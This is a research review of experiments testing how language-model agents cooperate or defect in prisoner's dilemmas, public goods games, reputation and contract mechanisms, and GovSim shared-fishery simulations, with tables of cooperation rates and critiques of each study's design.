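*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) uses a framework called MoralSim to test nine models in repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, first with a neutral description and then in three situations where cooperating is also the ethical choice. The paper measures cooperation as the share of cooperative moves in the prisoner's dilemma and the share of the endowment contributed in the public goods game, averaged across the two games.

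| Model | Reasoning | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | no | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | yes | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 0.0% | 7.9% |

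Under the neutral description, every ordinary model defected most of the time. GPT-4o scored the same as o3-mini, although it had contributed in 96 percent of Li and Shirado's trials. Llama-3.3-70B scored 19.9 percent but had contributed 94 percent of its tokens to the groups that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set up.

Differences in the games probably explain much of this. In MoralSim's main experiments, the opponent is a program that either always cooperates or always defects. Neither program responds to what the agent does, so defecting earns the agent more in every round, and an agent that retaliates lowers its own cooperation score. Half of the runs stop early if the agent earns too little. The Llama agents in the earlier experiment, by contrast, played with other Llama agents that were contributing too.

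Reasoning often lowers cooperation when the payoffs favour defection and the prompt gives no other reason to cooperate, but the choice of model and game can matter more. This is a narrower claim than the titles of the two 2025 papers suggest. The figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would play.

More recent work does not show a uniform move toward defection. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told open-source models that their partner would change each round. Several of the models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for people in comparable experiments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation still varies between providers and between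 generations of models.

### Moral framing

All nine models in MoralSim cooperated more when the game was set in an ethical context. In one context, business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings honestly. In another, two companies choose between a safe formula for a household cleaner and a cheaper, harmful one. In the third, rival AI companies decide whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. A company that does so alone captures 75 percent of new users, but if both do it, the scandal shrinks the market for both.

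Most models cooperated most under the contract and least in the privacy context. Backmann and colleagues note that breaking the contract harms only the other player, whereas defecting in the other two contexts harms outsiders. They suggest that the players' relationship may matter, since the contract is between partners and the other contexts involve competitors. If so, agents may respond more to the word "partner" than to how many people they harm.

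Agents still defected often under moral framing. Qwen3-235B cooperated only 7.9 percent of the time, and every model cooperated less when low earnings could end the run. Cooperation also lowered the agents' payoffs. On a scale where 0 is the worst available payoff in each round and 100 the best, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 67.7 to 24.4. An operator who cares about profit would thus have a reason to remove the moral language, which is the weakness Tewolde and colleagues see in prompting generally.

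### Populations of written strategies

The experiments described so far asked models for one move at a time. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model described its strategies in words, and GPT-4o converted them into Python programs that people could inspect before use. For each of three prompt styles, the researchers requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies from each model.

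The neutral strategies were almost identical to the cooperative ones. Both kinds usually opened with cooperation and then played something like tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may lean toward cooperation even when asked to be neutral, or may have trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game.

Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defected. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's strategies earned the following averages per round:

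| Opponent | Aggressive strategies earn | Cooperative strategies earn | Neutral strategies earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

As in a stag hunt, the best reply to either aggression or cooperation is the same attitude, so which attitude does better depends on how common each already is.

Willis and colleagues tested this with a Moran process, a simple model of evolution. Twelve players all play one another. The program then copies one player, with better odds for those that earned more, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This continues until only one attitude is left. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its initial share of the population.

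When the population began with four players of each attitude, aggressive players took over in 14 percent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4 percent with Claude's, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. When eight of the twelve began as aggressive, they took over in 66 percent of GPT-4o's runs and 36 percent of Claude's, compared with 67 percent by chance. The payoffs in the table explain GPT-4o's 66 percent. An aggressive player in that population meets seven aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, and its average payoffs across the eleven matches add up to about 21.4. A cooperative or neutral player's total is about the same, so neither side starts with an advantage and aggressive players take over about as often as chance would predict.

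Mistakes generally helped the aggressive strategies. The researchers gave each player a 10 percent chance per round of making the opposite of its intended move. From an equal start, aggressive takeovers with Claude's basic strategies rose from 4 to 15 percent. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognize, because a defection might be an accident, and so the case for retaliating is less clear.

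One of their prompt styles also bears on the dispute about reasoning, because it had the model criticize its own strategy and then rewrite it. In a game long enough for cooperation to be worthwhile, this extra deliberation made GPT-4o's aggressive strategies more cooperative, which raised their average payoff against one another from 1.81 to 2.20. It apparently made Claude's neutral strategies less cooperative, and their payoff against one another dropped from 2.98 to 2.50.

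These results show what could happen if people deploy agents with different instructions and copy whichever ones earn most. For these two models, such copying usually favours cooperation unless aggressive agents are already in the majority. The results do not measure how aggressive either model is by default, because the researchers explicitly asked for aggression.

### Longer memory

*The Memory Curse* (2026) finds that longer memory often reduces cooperation in repeated games by making agents less forgiving and more defensive, although some combinations of model and game stayed highly cooperative. The study tested seven models in four games of two or three players, each lasting 500 rounds, with nine lengths of visible history. Folk theorems suggest that a long memory would be useful, because a player who remembers a defection can punish it.

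Suppose an agent retaliates for as long as it can see a past defection. If its prompt shows only the last three rounds, a single mistaken defection disappears after three rounds. If the prompt shows hundreds of rounds, the mistake stays there for much of the game, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record. The threat of longer retaliation deters a calculating opponent more strongly, but it also makes accidental defections more damaging.

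In an older study with a contrary result, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play against a program that always defected. When the model could see the last ten rounds, it learned to defect and kept doing so. When it could see the full history, it soon began cooperating again and was cooperating fully after round 50. They attribute this partly to the model's difficulty drawing useful conclusions from long prompts. The higher cooperation was a failure to detect exploitation, so a cooperation rate alone cannot show whether longer memory made an agent play better or worse.

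### What the stated goal changes

An agent that defects in a one-shot game after being told to maximize its own points is following its instructions and the payoffs, so its defection reveals little about how it would behave with a different goal. Tewolde and colleagues give their agents this instruction, so it would be a mistake to read defection in their games without a mechanism as a sign of the model's character.

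Cooperation under the same instruction is ambiguous too. Fontana and colleagues told their models to get the most points they could in the long run, and Llama 2 still forgave an opponent that did not respond to its moves. This could reflect either poor play or a cooperative habit from training. The researchers had checked that the models could answer questions about the rules and the history, mostly with at least 80 percent accuracy, but a model can answer such questions correctly without working out the best strategy.

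In a repeated game, a selfish agent may do better by cooperating, depending on what it knows about when the game will end. The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* state that there will be ten rounds, and a known last round undermines cooperation between selfish players. Li and Shirado did not announce the number of rounds, so the poor results of their all-o1 groups are better evidence that the agents misjudged their own interest.

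A prompt can push an agent toward a goal without stating one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no explicit goal, but their prompt for choosing a group includes the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy", and the sample history they print includes the agent's rank. An agent could reasonably infer from both that it is supposed to win. In MoralSim's privacy context, the agent is the chief executive of a company that earns a unit of profit for each new user, a role that carries its own expectations.

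A badly worded goal can make cooperation the self-interested choice. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are penalties. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts, which the researchers reused unchanged from an earlier project, describe the goal as maximizing a reward. Defecting always brings the smaller penalty, so an agent that takes the goal literally and aims for the larger number will cooperate out of self-interest. For this reason, the researchers treat the five language versions as different prompts rather than translations of one.

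The direct way to measure the effect of a goal is to change only the sentence that states it. An experimenter could run the same game with an instruction to maximize the agent's own points, then the group's total, and then with no such instruction. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for similar checks and varies the framing of the instructions, the format of the agent's persona and the way the prompt presents its memory. Backmann and colleagues ran a more limited check on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in which three rewordings of the prompt changed cooperation by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. Because these rewordings kept the same meaning, the result does not show how the agents would respond to a different goal.

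## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts tested in games

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can all give selfish players a reason to cooperate. CoopEval (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) measures how often language models cooperate under each of them. Earlier studies tested one mechanism at a time, in one or two games. Tewolde and colleagues know of no earlier work that compared several mechanisms on the same agents or gave language models a mediator.

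### How CoopEval works

The benchmark uses the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. Six model configurations play them: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and with reasoning off, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, the cheapest of the six to run. All of these models now have successors. The configurations play against each other and against copies of themselves. Three repeats of each combination gave 8,586 decisions per configuration and more than 50,000 in total.

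The prompt gives the payoffs, labels the actions A0 and A1, and doesn't name the game, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer. It instructs the agent to maximize its own points. The agent replies with a percentage for each action, and the program uses those percentages to draw one at random, because language models are bad at randomizing by themselves.

Under repetition, the agent sees the last three rounds and reads that another round will follow with 80 percent probability. The program runs 15 rounds instead of stopping at random, and weights each by the probability that play would have reached it, so the first three rounds make up about half of the score. Under reputation, the agent gets a random new partner each round. The first-order version shows what the partner did in its last three rounds. The higher-order version adds a nested list of what the partner's earlier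 partners had done before they met it, what their own partners had done before that, and so on.

Mediators and contracts have to come from somewhere, and here the agents write them:

1. Each agent proposes a design. A mediator design names one action for each possible number of delegating players, and the mediator plays that action for all of them. A contract attaches a number of points to each action, which the player who takes that action collects from the others or, if the number is negative, pays to them.
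2. Every agent sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The one with the most approvals wins, and the program breaks ties at random.
3. The agents play under the winner. With a mediator, delegating is one more action to choose from. A contract takes effect only if every player signs it.

Without the vote, agents facing several near-identical proposals would have to guess which one the others were going to use.

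In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator defects if only one player delegates to it and cooperates if both do. A good contract might pay a player 1 point for cooperating and charge 1 point for defecting. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting then gains 1 point in the game but loses 2 in payments.

### Cooperation under each mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column below gives their averages on this scale, and the other columns give the average payoffs they report for each game, converted to the same scale.

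| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, first-order | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

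The same score means different things in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, it equals the share of cooperative choices. In the traveller's dilemma, it depends only on the lower of the two prices, because the sellers together always earn twice that price. A high score there also means the sellers are colluding.

The trust game differs from the others because the two players together get 20 points whenever the investor entrusts the money, whether the partner shares the returns or keeps everything. The score therefore equals the share of rounds in which the investor entrusted the money, and it would be a perfect 1 even if investors always did so and their partners always kept everything. Much of reputation's average comes from this game. Without the trust game, the first-order version would average 0.21 instead of 0.32.

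With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but in the public goods game it free-rode about 80 percent of the time. It was far more generous in Li and Shirado's public goods game, but their prompt didn't state a goal or ask the model to reason. Either difference could explain the result.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that models now defect with or without reasoning, possibly because developers train all of them on text that reasoning models produced. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because only Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off answered directly. Qwen3-30B is not a reasoning model, but the prompt told it to think step by step. Under the mechanisms, Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with reasoning off as with it on, and these two configurations performed best overall.

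Each combination had only three repeats, so single match-ups are weak evidence, and Tewolde and colleagues rely on the aggregate scores. Even in aggregate, the order of repetition (0.59 ± 0.14) and mediation (0.70 ± 0.08) is uncertain. Contracts and mediation score about the same in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and contracts' overall lead comes mostly from the public goods game. The gap between contracts and either kind of reputation is too large for these margins to explain.

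### Where mediators and contracts fail

In most settings, at least one proposed mechanism won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. Much of the trouble with mediators came after the vote, when GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o correctly identified delegating as the dominant choice but still spread its probability over several actions to "stay unpredictable", which makes sense in rock-paper-scissors but lowers its expected payoff here.

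A refusal does more harm in a larger group. Suppose one of the six configurations never delegates and the mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates. The chance that a randomly drawn group contains no refuser is (5/6)², or 69 percent, for a pair and (5/6)³, or 58 percent, for a trio. If two configurations refuse, the chance for a trio falls to 30 percent. This fits the drop in mediation's score from 0.83 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.47 in the public goods game. A contract also needs everyone's signature, but the agents signed winning contracts more reliably than they delegated to winning mediators.

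Some of the proposed mediators were also badly designed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was a Nash equilibrium in 80 to 89 percent of cases. The rate was roughly 22 percent lower in the other two games, largely because of poor proposals by GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.2. One sample prompt in the paper describes a mediator that plays A0, the cooperative action, whether one player delegates or both do. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to this mediator has the same effect as cooperating, so a player still does better by defecting.

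No mediator of this kind can make delegating weakly dominant in the trust game. If the mediator defects for a lone delegator, an investor who delegates gets 6 when the partner shares on its own, but would have got 10 by entrusting the money directly. If it cooperates for a lone delegator, an investor who delegates gets 0 instead of 4 when the partner keeps the returns. Delegating is therefore a good choice only for a player who expects the other to delegate too.

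Contracts for the trust game were also hard to write. The same schedule of payments applies to both roles, and a partner who keeps the returns gains 10 points, so the payments have to favor cooperating over defecting by at least 10 points. A difference of 1 point is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, and half a point is enough in the public goods game. Claude's trust-game contracts made cooperation stable 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 percent for the other models. In the public goods game, 94 percent of all proposed contracts made contributing weakly dominant.

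A contract can help the group while hurting one member, because payments between players cancel out in the average. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the rescaled measure, more than it would have earned under universal cooperation, and Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. The margin on that figure is 0.62, so a few disastrous runs may explain it. Claude's low score would also fit Tewolde and colleagues' description of it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

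These contracts covered games with two to four actions, and the program enforced them perfectly and at no cost to the players. The score of 0.80 therefore measures only whether models can write, choose and follow a sensible agreement that nobody can break. If agents could take any amount of a resource, and someone had to find out how much they took, the contract would be harder to write and enforcement would no longer be free.

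Complexity seems to be a problem even in an easy game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which mutual cooperation pays 5. The average payoff was 3.67 with no mechanism and between 4.71 and 4.96 under mediation, repetition and both kinds of reputation. The average was only 4.33 under contracts, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still failed to settle on hunting the stag.

### What happens when users switch to the best-paid model

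An average over all match-ups treats the six configurations as equally common. In practice, people would drop an agent that earned little and copy one that earned more. Replicator dynamics is a calculation of where this leads. Let x_i be the share of the population that uses model i, and let f_i be the average payoff of that model against the current mix. Tewolde and colleagues start with equal shares and update them 1,000 times by the rule

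new x_i = x_i · e^(0.1 f_i) / Σ_j x_j · e^(0.1 f_j).

The numerator makes a model's share grow faster the higher its payoff, and the denominator rescales the shares to sum to 1. Since payoffs depend on the other models present, a model can do well early on and badly later.

In an unmodified prisoner's dilemma with one model that always cooperates and one that always defects, the defector earns exactly 1 point more whatever the proportion of each, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, at each step. After 50 steps there are about 148 defectors for every cooperator, and the average payoff has dropped from 1.5 to nearly 1.

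The next case adds the good mediator, with one model that always delegates and another that always defects. The defector gets 1 against everybody, because the mediator defects for anyone who delegates alone. The delegator gets 1 against a defector and 2 against another delegator, so it earns 1 + x on average, where x is the share of delegators. Delegators are ahead from the start, and their lead widens as they spread. The population's average payoff rises from 1.25 toward 2.

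The results with real models follow this pattern:

| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the unmodified games, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated much. GPT-4o also does badly under the mechanisms, but there it's because it defects or randomizes when cooperating would earn it more. A model's initial payoff can be misleading. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the initial mix but the second-lowest by the end, after the population had changed.

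Repetition is the most impressive mechanism because it needs no enforcer. The starting mix should also matter most for repetition, since both grim trigger and the cooperative strategies that Willis and colleagues tested need enough cooperative partners to do well. CoopEval starts every run from equal shares, so a score of 0.99 does not show that repetition would establish cooperation in a population of mostly defectors.

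The models also do not learn or change during the calculation. Selection uses a table of payoffs that the experimenters have already measured, and it can only choose among six general-purpose configurations. None of them had extra training or special software for exploiting cooperators. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents with such training or software to future work, but an operator who wanted to profit from others' cooperation would presumably build one.

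They could not run the calculation for reputation because it requires a table of fixed payoffs for one model against another. With reputation, an agent's payoff depends on its whole sequence of partners and on what those partners had seen.

### Why public records did so little

Reputation did far worse than repetition with the same games and models, partly because cooperation was already low before anyone had a reputation. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini configurations free-rode or undercut 50 to 100 percent of the time.

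After that, agents did little to reward a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. This may reflect timing rather than distrust of cooperators, because agents lack a history only in the first round, and by later rounds the deciding agent may already have met several defectors. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of their justifications and almost never mentioned reciprocity.

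The agents punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just defected. But like Cara in the earlier example, a punisher then has a defection on its own record, and only higher-order records show the reason for it. Agents that had such records cooperated no more than agents without them. Either the models did not work out which agent had defected first, or the nested list was too hard to follow.

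Tewolde and colleagues go further and suggest that higher-order information does more harm than good, but the data support this only weakly. Nearly two-thirds of the overall gap between the first-order and higher-order versions comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also varied the length of the history and the continuation probability, which gives five comparisons in all. The first-order version did better in three and the higher-order version in two.

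In the same tests, the average payoff under first-order reputation fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, although a longer future should make cooperation more attractive. The scoring may explain part of this decline. The first round makes up about 30 percent of the score at a probability of 0.7, but only somewhat more than 10 percent at 0.9. If cooperation starts fairly high and then decays, a lower probability therefore produces a better score even when the agents behave identically. Shorter histories also tended to help, which fits the finding in *The Memory Curse* that longer memory often reduces cooperation. Changing the continuation probability or the history length had little effect on the results for repetition.

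Both reputation systems worked well in the stag hunt, bringing average payoffs to at least 4.89 out of 5. The agents could evidently use records of past play to coordinate with changing partners when nobody gained by betraying a cooperator. They failed to keep cooperating when betrayal brought a higher payoff.

### A reputation system that did work

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the opposite. Its RepuNet system raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 9 percent to 93 percent.

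Twenty agents take part, all running on GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. Half are described as rational and self-interested, and half as altruistic. After each encounter, an agent writes a one- or two-sentence assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and another of itself. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future rounds. It may also gossip about the partner to a third agent, who judges the story's credibility by the gossiper's reputation and by how much earlier gossip turned out to be unreliable. The prompts leave all of these decisions to the model.

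Ren and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a scheme in which residents can volunteer to use less electricity, and an investment game in which a trustee may break an agreement to share the returns. The figures are cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
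|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, and it rarely served as a warning, since about 90 percent of it was positive. The written reputations accounted for most of the increase in cooperation. The paper slightly overstates their effect when it puts cooperation without them below 20 percent, which is true only of the version with neither reputations nor gossip. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system also reached 95 percent cooperation with both Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10 and 25 percent respectively without it.

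The altruistic descriptions cannot fully explain these cooperation rates. If every agent counts equally, the 9 percent rate without RepuNet means that the altruistic half cooperated at most 18 percent of the time, and the 93 percent rate with it means that the self-interested half cooperated at least 86 percent of the time. The payoffs don't explain the difference either. Ren and colleagues use 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. A player who defects once gains 2 and can lose 2 in every later round, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in CoopEval.

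Several other things differ:

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | six configurations mixed | one model at a time |
| Motives in the prompt | maximize own points | half altruistic, half self-interested |
| What agents know of a partner | list of recent moves | written assessment and score |
| Standard of good conduct | none given | trustworthiness, helpfulness, competence |
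| Partners | random | agents can keep or drop them |
| Rounds that count most | early | last five |

Partner choice looks like the most important of these. In CoopEval, an agent that meets a known defector has to play anyway, and it can punish the defector only by defecting, which spoils its own record. An agent in RepuNet can drop the defector instead, and nobody mistakes this punishment for a betrayal. Ren and colleagues saw cooperators form tight clusters and leave agents with low reputations isolated. Isolating defectors could also raise the measured cooperation rate without changing any agent's behaviour, if the isolated agents play fewer games than the rest.

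The standard used to judge conduct may also matter. The proof that reputation can sustain cooperation depends on players sharing a definition of who is in good standing. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately let agents form their own definitions, and suggest trying a built-in norm next. RepuNet prompts every agent to rate others and itself on their inclination to help and cooperate. Writing a paragraph about how cooperative it is nudges an agent toward cooperating, regardless of what others will think of it.

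The experiments that remove parts of RepuNet cannot separate these explanations, because none of them keeps the written assessments while assigning partners at random. Ren and colleagues find that agents with better reputations cooperate more. But reputations in this system come from observed behaviour, so that correlation would appear even if no agent cared about its reputation.

The two findings are therefore compatible. CoopEval is better evidence of how a public record alone affects strangers told to pursue their own interests. RepuNet shows that reputation can work in a richer setup, but that setup includes altruistic instructions for half the agents, which the designer of an open marketplace could not count on.

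### Earlier work on controlling what agents see

*Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents Using Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2024) gives some indirect support to the idea that partner choice matters. In the experiment, 20 agents running on Llama 3 70B were placed in a random network, and each played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours. The network stayed fixed during each run, so agents could not drop a neighbour. A separate controller, trained by trial and error to maximize the group's total payoff, decided what each agent would see in every round, but it could not change the payoffs or the agents' choices.

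Chen and colleagues compared the controller with fixed displays, using ten runs of each:

| What agents see | Average cooperation | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Controller decides | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and the neighbourhood's long-run cooperation | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and the partner's long-run cooperation | 11% | 4% |

Telling agents how often their partner had cooperated in the past nearly eliminated cooperation. Agents who saw only the last moves could recover from a bad start. In separate tests, they always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and each cooperated about half of the time after mutual defection. Both members of a pair would therefore cooperate after about a quarter of mutual defections, and would then keep cooperating. A long-run record makes this recovery less likely. Most pairs began badly, so most records were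 poor, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor record made agents less forgiving.

The tests also indicate that a controller can do better than any fixed display by showing agents high cooperation rates and hiding low ones. After a round of mutual cooperation, agents who read that they and their neighbours rarely cooperated always defected, while after mutual defection, agents who read that everyone often cooperated always cooperated. The information agents read is true but selective, and an agent would be right to want the parts it isn't shown. Since the controller could also use the same fixed display every round, a well-trained one should do at least as well as the best fixed display.

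With no history of earlier rounds, Llama 3 initially defected every time. Chen and colleagues added a sentence asking it to act as if it were taking part in the scenario, which raised first-round cooperation to about 50 percent. They kept the sentence because they wanted some agents to try cooperating. A population that always opened with defection might have given a different ranking.

Information about a partner's past did little good or did harm in the two experiments where agents could not leave their assigned partners, and it helped a great deal in the one where they could. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. A direct test would be to give RepuNet's agents random partners while they keep writing assessments, and to let CoopEval's agents refuse a match.

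## Shared-resource simulations and why groups exhaust the stock

In the games above, the payoffs stay the same from round to round, but overusing a common-pool resource leaves less for later. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether groups of generative agents can preserve such a resource on their own.

### The rules of the fishery

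Five agents share a lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once.
2. The program makes each agent's catch public.
3. The agents talk freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the fish stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. In two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. All five agents run on the same model and get the same instructions, which Piatti and colleagues worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

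The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that still lets the stock grow back to its current level. If the lake holds h tons and the remaining fish multiply by g, the threshold is

f = max { x : g(h − x) ≥ h }.

Because the fish double, f is half the stock. In a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes just 2 tons more than this, the lake is empty after three months:

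| Stock at the start of | Each takes 10 tons | Each takes 12 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 2 | 100 | 80 |
| Month 3 | 100 | 40 |
| Month 4 | 100 | 0 |

In the third month, the overfishing agents try to catch 60 tons, but only 40 are left. They finish with about 32 tons each, while agents who keep to 10 tons a month catch 120 each over the year. Early damage is easy to repair. If the lake is down to 80 tons, one month of catching 6 tons each leaves 50, which grows back to 100.

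For an agent that looks only one month ahead, an overfished lake resembles a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 2. A ton left in the water becomes two tons, but if the five agents share them equally, the agent that left it gets back only 0.4 tons. An agent that looks further ahead has more reason to hold back. If the others take 10 tons each, it can take the remaining 60 in the first month, but that is only half of what it could have caught over the year.

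Piatti and colleagues use several measures because a group can do well on one and badly on another:

- Survival time is the number of months the stock lasts, and the survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve.
- Gain is the average total catch per agent.
- Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of 600 tons, which is twelve months at 50 tons.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so equal catches score 100 percent.
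- Over-usage is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit.

### Results from 2024 onward

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios. The pooled results for 13 models were:

| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Gain per agent (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
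| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

GPT-4o's survival rate is 8 out of 15 runs. Most of the eight models in the last row emptied the stock in the first month, and their gain of about 20 is the full stock divided by five.

The pooled rate understates how well the best models did in the fishery, which was the easiest scenario. Piatti and colleagues suggest it was easiest because the agents only had to track fish, whereas shepherds had to work out how sheep affect grass. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the fishery, with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo sustained it for all twelve months in every run, as did DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not included. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and the Llama models, the fishery collapsed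 within about two months.

Groups could survive and still catch less than the lake allowed. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught the full 120 tons each, but GPT-4o's caught only 71.3 because they left far more fish than they needed to.

By late 2025, some small commercial models could manage the fishery too. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used groups of four, which makes the task slightly easier because the limit for a full lake rises to 12.5 tons each. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini (called GPT-5.1-mini in the paper's appendix) survived every run and caught 120 tons per agent. Llama-3.3-70B survived only 20 percent of runs and Mistral Large 33 percent.

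A 2026 model did much worse without conversation. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 games in which five agents on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weights model, could not talk to each other. With an ordinary prompt, their survival score in the fishery was 46.5 percent. This appears to be the average share of the twelve monthly rounds that the stock lasted, since the lowest score in the paper, 8.3 percent, equals one round in twelve. If so, the stock lasted between five and six months on average.

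None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the original fishery is evidently no longer a hard test for the better ones. Recent studies have made it harder. Some forbid conversation or plant defectors, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) requires each agent to obtain seven tons a month while the lake's capacity shrinks.

### What conversation adds

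In a fishery that continues for many months, an agent can benefit from restraint if the others also hold back, so even non-binding talk can help agents settle on a common limit. Piatti and colleagues removed the conversation step for the four models that had survived more than 10 percent of runs. They report that conversation reduced over-usage by 21 percent in one part of the paper and 22 percent in another, but do not specify whether this is a relative change or a difference in percentage points.

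Over-usage is also hard to compare between studies. Llama-3-70B emptied the stock within two months in both the original experiments and the reproduction, but its over-usage was 38.7 percent in the first and 100 percent in the second. The two teams presumably calculated over-usage differently.

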